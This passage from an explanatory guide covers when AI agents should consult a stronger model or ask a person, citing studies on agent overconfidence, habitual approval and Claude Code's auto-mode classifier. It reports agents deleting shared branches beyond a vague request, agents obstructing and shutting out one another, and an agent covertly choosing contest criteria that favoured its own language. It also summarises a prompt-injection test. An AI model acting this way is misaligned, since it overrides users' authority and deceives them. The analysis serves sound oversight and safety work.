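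It also describes output as the advisor's largest cost. At Fable 5.2's prices, that is true only when the transcript is shorter than about 8,000 tokens, unless the developer turns on caching for the advisor. Caching saves money from about the third call. In Claude Code, Anthropic doesn't cache the transcript for the advisor, so every call incurs the full cost of reading it again.

### When a consultation pays

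By the formula for comparing choices, a consultation is worthwhile when the rise in the chance of success, multiplied by (*V* + *L*), exceeds its price. Suppose Ruth's agent has read a restaurant's cancellation terms and concluded that they cover illness, and a misreading would spoil the booking. There is a 5% chance that it has misread them. The advisor would notice a misreading 60% of the time, and the agent would act on the correction 80% of the time. Consulting then raises the chance of success by

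0.05 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 2.4 percentage points

With *V* at 100 and *L* at 200, that is worth 7.2. If the consultation costs 2, the agent should ask, even though it is probably right. It should skip the consultation only if the chance that it misread the terms is below about 1.4%.

So the agent shouldn't wait until it judges that it is stuck. But if it wrongly estimates that it is 99% likely to be right, it will value the consultation at 1.44, which is less than the price, and carry on without it.

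### Does the cheaper model notice that it needs help?

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Another agent running the same model then estimated the chance of success from the record of the work, without running any code.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Estimate three quarters through | Estimate after the work |
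|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

All three were far too confident once the work was finished. Their confidence during the work was little use either, because on average it fell by almost the same amount on tasks that the agent solved as on tasks that it failed.

To know when to ask, an agent only needs to be less confident on the tasks it will fail; its percentages don't have to be accurate. Kaddour and colleagues measured how often a solved task received a higher confidence estimate than a failed one. For estimates made after the work, this happened in 51% to 58% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Estimates made before the work did slightly better (53% to 64%), though the difference could be chance.

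Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every tool call on SWE-bench Verified. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. This is the opposite of the falling confidence in the table, perhaps because Barkan and colleagues asked the agent that was doing the work.

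They also offered models a series of coding contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, chosen so that each model could complete about half. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. After some failures, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more, mainly by accepting fewer contracts, but barely improved at identifying which ones they could complete. Telling an agent to consult its advisor more often may similarly produce more calls without better timing.

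Asking a reviewer to look for bugs before estimating the chance that a patch is correct helped some models. In one case, a reviewer without this instruction gave a patch an 85% chance of being correct. A reviewer with it noticed that other code would drop the new field from the output, and gave the patch 25%. The patch failed. With GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered estimates by about the same amount for good and bad patches, so it didn't help tell them apart.

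These models are no longer the newest, and Barkan and colleagues found that overconfidence on single-step tasks was falling from one Claude model to the next. Anthropic says Opus models usually call the advisor at an appropriate rate. But stronger working models gain less from an advisor.

### From routing questions to timing advice

Developers had tried other ways to combine cheap and expensive models before they used advisors. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) tests three such systems. FrugalGPT is a cascade, in which a cheap model answers first, a program scores the answer, and a stronger model takes over if the score is low. RouteLLM is a router, which chooses between two models before either starts. In AutoMix, the cheap model checks its own answer before the system decides whether to pass the question to a stronger one.

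All three choose a model for the whole task, which suits short questions better than long ones. When a cascade escalates, it discards the cheap model's work. In the test on SWE-bench Verified, the cheap model cost $11.48 for 50 tasks and the strong one $45.90, so a cascade costs less than the strong model only if it accepts more than about a quarter of the cheap model's results. The cheap model solved only 18% of the tasks, so even a checker that accepted exactly the correct results wouldn't have saved money. AutoMix solved 52% of the tasks for $59.68, while the strong model alone solved 62%.

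Later systems make the choice during the work. STEER passes individual reasoning steps between a small and a large model, and SWE-Protégé trains a small coding model to detect when it needs an expert. Sowietzki and colleagues keep the models unchanged and train a separate controller, ARIA, to decide when to call the advisor. They used Gemini 3 Flash as the cheaper model and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the advisor, with at most four consultations per task. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the total cost of running all the tasks.

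| When the cheaper model gets advice | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | τ²-bench (customer service) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 18.0%, $11.48 | 21.3%, $9.76 | 72.5%, $5.07 |
| Once, at the start | 24.0%, $10.90 | 24.0%, $11.34 | 70.0%, $5.69 |
| When the coordinating model asks | 29.3%, $15.77 | 30.0%, $18.47 | 87.5%, $6.16 |
| At random points | 28.0%, $17.33 | 30.7%, $22.25 | 85.8%, $8.24 |
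| At every decision point, up to the limit | 34.0%, $21.39 | 35.3%, $27.94 | 87.5%, $9.01 |
| At the start, the end and when progress stalls | 41.3%, $21.50 | 34.7%, $27.47 | 83.3%, $7.13 |
| When ARIA decides | 48.0%, $22.09 | 34.7%, $24.93 | 93.3%, $7.77 |
| Stronger model does all the work | 62.0%, $45.90 | 51.3%, $60.99 | 98.3%, $22.50 |

When the coordinating model decided for itself when to ask for advice, it asked only about once every two tasks, mostly in the last third of the work. On SWE-bench, a simple rule for when to ask worked much better than the model's own judgement, but it also led to far more requests. In customer service tasks, the model's judgement worked better than the rule and cost less.

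ARIA decides when to consult the stronger model based on how far the work has got, whether the latest action produced an error, and whether the agent has already had advice. These factors define 24 possible situations, and ARIA learned from about 150 practice runs which ones justify a consultation. It doesn't ask any model how confident it is. On SWE-bench, more than half of its consultations came just before the agent submitted its work. In customer service, 82% came during the later steps, before the final answer.

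Each SWE-bench score comes from 150 attempts, so the standard error of the difference between two scores is nearly 6 points. ARIA's 20-point lead over random timing is convincing, but its 6.7-point lead over the simple rule could be due to chance. The simple rule needs no training, so it is the better place to start.

### Choosing a trigger

A call to the advisor at a fixed stage is easy to enforce, but the right stage depends on the work. A single call at the start helped little in these tests, probably because the advisor had nothing to read except the task. Anthropic similarly found that scores fell by 3 to 4 points when it reminded agents to consult the advisor before their second turn, on tasks where they normally waited until at least the seventh.

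Requiring the agent to consult after it has read what it needs, but before it first changes a file, works better for code. With this rule and some related instructions, Haiku 4.5's pass rate on a coding test rose by about 7.5 points, but its score on a web research test fell by about 4. Opus improved by 7 to 10 points on tasks where it had asked too rarely, but it also began asking when there was nothing to plan, and the overall effect was roughly zero.

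A harness can also count failures and call the advisor when they reach a limit. Under the coding brief described earlier, a sub-agent must stop after two failed attempts at the same test, which would be a natural moment for the call. This trigger adds no cost while the work goes well. It misses work that is wrong but passes its tests, and it would rarely fire in customer service, where giving a customer the wrong information produces no error message. Neither Anthropic nor Sowietzki and colleagues report testing a system that used failures as the only trigger.

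For coding, a sensible combination is to consult the stronger model after the initial reading, after the same test fails twice, and before delivery if an error would have serious consequences. The agent can still ask at other times, but the important consultations don't depend on it noticing a problem.

### Advice that the agent ignores

Even with better timing, the cheaper model may ignore the advice it gets. Ignoring relevant advice was the main fault in 58% of ARIA's failures on SWE-bench. An AI judge classified the failures, and people who checked a sample confirmed the pattern. In customer service, agents ignored less than 7% of the advice.

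*Collective Reasoning, Single-Writer Execution* (2026) describes a system in which specialist models advise one working agent. In 12 cases the specialists proposed a different next step. The agent kept its own plan in ten and adopted part of the advice in the other two, where the advice contained specific knowledge. The agent may have been right to refuse in some of those cases, but money spent on advice is wasted if the advice doesn't change the agent's plan.

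In its suggested prompt, Anthropic tells the cheaper model to give the advice serious weight and to depart from it only if a step fails or the evidence contradicts a specific claim. If the model's own findings conflict with the advice, it should call the advisor again and describe the conflict.

Developers can't always check whether the agent followed the advice, because Anthropic encrypts the advice when the newest Opus model is the advisor. Advice from Opus 4.8 is readable, so it is a better choice while a developer is still testing whether the consultations change anything.

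## When an agent should stop and ask a person

A stronger model can help Ruth's agent recognize that a restaurant's cancellation terms are ambiguous, but only Ruth can decide whether to accept the risk and let the agent spend her money. If the agent asks her too often, though, she may start saying yes without reading the question.

Much of the data on this comes from Claude Code, where people approve or refuse individual actions, answer the agent's questions and interrupt it while it works.

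### The threshold for asking

The formula for comparing choices also gives the point at which an agent should ask. Let *p*ₛ be the chance that the agent is right on its own and *C*ₛ the cost of its work, and let *p*ₕ and *C*ₕ be the same quantities when it turns to a person. Acting alone is at least as good as asking when

*p*ₛ*V* − (1 − *p*ₛ)*L* − *C*ₛ ≥ *p*ₕ*V* − (1 − *p*ₕ)*L* − *C*ₕ

which simplifies to

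*p*ₛ ≥ *p*ₕ − (*C*ₕ − *C*ₛ)/(*V* + *L*)

In Ruth's case, the person is right 97% of the time and costs 60, while the agent costs 5. With *V* at 100 and *L* at 200, the agent should act alone if its chance of being right is at least 0.97 − 55/300, or about 0.79. It is right 80% of the time, which is just above the threshold. When the guests are flying in and *L* is 1,000, the threshold rises to 0.97 − 55/1,100 = 0.92, so the agent should ask.

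A cost of 60 suits a request that takes up a lot of Ruth's time. A short question costs less, which raises the threshold:

| Extra cost of asking | Threshold if *L* = 200 | Threshold if *L* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 15 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

If the agent prepares a question that Ruth can answer in seconds, it should ask unless it is at least 96% likely to be right. If asking costs an extra 55 and *V* + *L* is below about 57, the threshold is negative, so the agent shouldn't ask, however unsure it is. It also shouldn't ask if the person is no more likely to be right than the agent.

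Current models tend to overrate their own work, so an agent may wrongly conclude that it is above the threshold. A developer who knows how often the agent has succeeded at similar tasks can better decide when it must ask.

### Three reasons to ask

Sometimes the agent lacks information about what the person wants. Ruth hasn't said whether her mother would prefer lunch or an early dinner, and the agent can't find out by searching. The question is worth asking if the answer would change the booking. If every remaining restaurant offers both at the same price, the question can wait.

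When the agent doubts that its work is correct, asking Ruth is usually not the best remedy. For example, if it is unsure whether the quoted price for thirty guests includes service, it can reread the menu, ring the restaurant or escalate to a stronger model.

An agent should also ask when it lacks the authority to act. Suppose the restaurant wants a £600 deposit, and Ruth hasn't said that the agent may pay one. The agent is 99.9% sure that she would agree. It should pay according to the formula, since 0.999 is above any threshold in the table. But *p* measures only the chance that paying turns out well. The agent still needs Ruth's permission to spend her money, however sure it is that she would agree.

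Adding the harm of acting without permission to *L* would not fix this, because the formula counts *L* only when the result is wrong. Acting without permission does harm even when the result is right, because Ruth can no longer rely on the limits she sets. A limit that the agent could ignore whenever it was confident would also give the least protection against an overconfident agent. The agent should therefore first rule out anything it has no permission to do, then use the formula to compare the remaining choices, which include asking for permission.

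Ruth can also give permission in advance, for example by saying that the agent may pay refundable deposits of up to £300. The agent can then ask fewer questions without relying on its own confidence. Some permission is implicit, since someone who asks for a booking presumably accepts that the restaurant will learn her name. The decision is harder when it isn't clear how much a request covers.

All three reasons appear in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed why Claude Code stops work of its own accord. The most common reasons were:

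| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Offering a choice and clarifying a request mostly concern what the user wants, and together make up 48% of the reasons. Requests for access or approval concern authority and make up 23%. Gathering test results is closest to doubt about correctness. These groupings are rough, since a choice between two approaches can also be a technical question, and Claude itself sorted the reasons.

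### How people supervise Claude Code

The same study found that people give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share is over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

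Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action beforehand to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. Watching works better for code, which a user can test and undo, than for a payment that goes through before anyone notices.

In the study, Claude asked questions more often than people interrupted it, and the difference grew as tasks got harder. Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, so it seems to have some sense of when it is uncertain, but the study doesn't show that it asked at the right moments or that the questions were necessary. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Claude probably should have asked for help before some of these.

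Irreversible actions need a person's permission, but they are rare. Of nearly a million tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible, such as emailing a customer. At that rate, an agent that makes 500 calls would need about four approvals. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, so an agent that makes bookings would probably need more.

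### Habitual approval

In its original default mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%. Most requests are for safe, routine commands that a careful reviewer would also approve, so these rates don't prove that users are careless.

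For a controlled coding study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more approval requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed.

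The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker because people who choose manual approval may do different work, and because a model graded the harm.

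The threshold for asking assumed that a person is right 97% of the time, but habit makes people less accurate. Suppose an agent's action is right 95% of the time, and someone reviews it as attentively as the testers did. If every error they catch gets fixed, the chance of a right result rises only to 95.7%. That increase is worth 2 when *L* is 200 and 7.5 when *L* is 1,000, but after fifty requests it is worth less than 1 and less than 3. Each unnecessary request therefore takes up a person's time and makes the next, possibly important, request less useful.

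People are more critical of plans, and reject 39% of those Claude presents for approval. Plans may be wrong more often than individual commands, but a plan also gives a person something to judge, such as whether the agent has understood the goal. Asking Ruth about a whole plan is probably a better use of her attention than asking her twenty questions about individual web pages.

### How auto mode decides what may proceed

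Auto mode hands most of these approvals to the classifier. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, newer versions also start in auto mode on other plans. The harness takes each action through the following steps:

1. It applies any rules the user has set, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a question.
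2. It lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project, since the user can review and reverse those edits.
3. It sends almost everything else, including most commands and new sub-agents, to the classifier.

The classifier is a separate model that reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue it into a bad decision. It checks each action against more than twenty kinds of harm, such as permanently destroying data, sending internal data outside the company or changing systems that other people share, and then considers whether the user authorised the action. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete the copies on a shared server. Auto mode blocks this because the request was vague and the deletion was permanent.

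The classifier therefore only judges whether the user has already granted authority. Limits stated in conversation work the same way, according to Anthropic's documentation. If a user tells Claude to wait for a review before publishing, the classifier blocks publishing until the user lifts the limit, even if Claude believes the condition has been met. Such a limit can disappear when the harness compresses a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

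The classifier works in two stages to limit false alarms. A quick first pass blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's employees, and a slower second look at those cases reduced this to 0.4%. The full system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent to the action.

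When auto mode's classifier blocks an action, the agent first looks for a safer way to continue. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, the classifier would block about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones out of 10,000. If the agent asked the person about every block, five out of six questions would be unnecessary, and people would soon learn to approve them. Instead, auto mode returns to asking the person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The user can also review a blocked action and approve it by hand.

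OpenAI's Codex has a comparable mode, called Auto-review. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested both products with 720 attempts to mislead the agent through malicious instructions in the material it read. None succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But the newest Claude models also resisted nearly all the attacks without auto mode, so the gap mostly reflects the models and is weak evidence about the two approval systems. Within Codex, Auto-review lowered the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%, which suggests that automatic review is useful there too.

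Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A careful person who knows the system may well do better than the classifier, as long as the agent asks rarely enough that they stay careful.

### Asking at the right time

Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's request or a skill relies on them. This reduces interruptions, but an agent can waste a lot of work when it doesn't know what the user wants. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that spends 30 steps building a quarterly report before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters.

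They measured how much such delays matter by removing a piece of information from 84 task descriptions and supplying it at a fixed point in the work. The missing piece might be the goal (what to produce) or an input (which data to use). The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on short tasks that use office and web tools, and on coding tasks.

| When the information arrives | Goal, tool tasks | Input, tool tasks | Goal, coding | Input, coding |
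|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

On the tool tasks, an early answer about the goal nearly doubled the success rate, but most of that benefit was gone 30% of the way through the work. Gulati and colleagues conclude that questions about goals help only in the first 10% of the work, while questions about inputs remain useful until about halfway. The coding results fit this less well, because agents that learned the goal very late still scored 25 points higher than agents that never learned it. Some of the coding tasks took only one step, which makes late answers look more useful than they are.

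The table offers little support for the abstract's other claim, that asking after the midpoint is worse than never asking. The strongest support comes from input on tool tasks, where an answer at the 90% point lowered success from 33% to 25%, a difference of about two cases out of 28. It is safer to conclude that an agent should ask as early as it can, and that a late answer is often still useful.

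In a separate test, models could ask a simulated user questions whenever they liked. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 completed 3% of its sessions and Claude completed 11%. The tasks were so hard that even agents with full instructions mostly failed, so these results are weak evidence about whether asking more often helps.

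Instructions alone may not teach a model when to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, report that models given only a prompt either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They instead trained a model with one reward for questions whose answers make the correct result more likely and another for asking only when the query is ambiguous. For coding, *CONTRA* (2026) generates many candidate questions, keeps those that pass checks on their meaning and on the behaviour of the resulting program, and asks at most a fixed number. For Ruth's agent, this would mean dropping any question whose possible answers all lead to the same restaurant.

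### Contradictory instructions for one server

Sometimes an agent discovers partway through a task that its instructions conflict with somebody else's. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which three copies of one model worked on the same server. Anthropic told each copy to rewrite the server's program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. It ran the experiment 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time.

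With every model, the agents quickly assumed the others were interfering on purpose, and they obstructed one another. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent shutting the others out or never reached a settlement. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some of these one agent had first won by force and then backed down. In other runs, all but one of the agents gave up.

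In many of the runs that ended in a truce, the agents undid the damage, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a person to intervene. Anthropic doesn't report how often they asked.

A truce between agents may not be good for the people who gave them their instructions. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language produced the fastest program, and the losers abandoned their own instructions. The agent using Rust had privately looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. Even in a fair contest, the agents would have been settling something none of them had the authority to decide. An agent could be certain of its own instructions, and even that its language was the best choice, and still have no right to overrule the other agents' users.

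The agents should have stopped and asked a person as soon as they realised that someone else was changing the same program. Developers testing how agents handle such conflicts should therefore count how often the agents ask a person, as well as how often they settle the conflict themselves.

### One person and many agents

Asking a person becomes harder when that person supervises many agents. Groth (2026), in *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, describes running a software company alone with agents. He used to have several working at once and was the only link between them, so he copied bug reports from one to another and tried to remember which agent was changing what. Now each product or area has a coordinating agent that hands out the work and collects questions. A top-level agent sends him one message each morning listing what needs his attention. He still makes the decisions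 about taste, direction and money.

One of his products merged 662 sets of changes in five days, or about 132 a day. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take eleven hours a day, so he leaves that to separate reviewing agents. His numbers measure output, not whether the software got better, but they show how little of that output one person can check.

Asking questions together saves a person's attention because they only have to recall the context once. Suppose Ruth needs 4 minutes to remember where the planning stands and 1 minute to answer a question. Five separate questions take her 25 minutes, while one message with all five takes 9. But if the agent holds back a question about the goal until it has four others, it may do a lot of work on a wrong guess. It makes sense to send one set of questions after some initial reading and another before the first step that can't be undone.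 A question that can't wait should go immediately.

The agent can keep working while it waits for a reply. If Ruth hasn't answered about the deposit, it can still look for accessible taxis and draft the invitation without the address. It can also work from the most likely answer if the work is easy to discard, which saves time when the guess is right. But it can't treat silence as permission, so it has to wait for Ruth's reply before paying the deposit.

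In March 2026, Claude Code ended a run if it reached the limit on blocked actions and no user was there to answer. According to Anthropic's later documentation, it skips the blocked action and continues with the rest of the work.

### When a sub-agent runs into the problem

A sub-agent usually can't tell which questions the user has already answered. In Groth's arrangement, it asks the coordinating agent, which passes on to Groth only the questions that need him. This works well for missing information, because Ruth may already have told the coordinating agent that her mother dislikes loud music. If three sub-agents have the same question, the coordinating agent can also ask it just once. Sub-agents can send it their doubts about correctness too, and it can often settle them by running a test or checking a source.

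A coordinating agent can't give a sub-agent permission that it doesn't have itself. If a sub-agent asks whether it may pay the deposit, the coordinating agent should say yes only if Ruth has authorised the payment. Otherwise it should pass the sub-agent's exact request to her, because a summary such as "the restaurant needs confirmation" could lead her to approve a payment without realising it.

The same confusion arises in auto mode. Inside a sub-agent, the coordinating agent's brief looks like an instruction from the user, so everything in it appears authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the sub-agent starts, when it can still compare the brief with what the user said. It then checks the sub-agent's actions and reviews the full record at the end, in case the sub-agent was misled by something it read. If that last review finds a problem, the harness puts a warning at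 the top of the sub-agent's report, and the coordinating agent decides how to respond.
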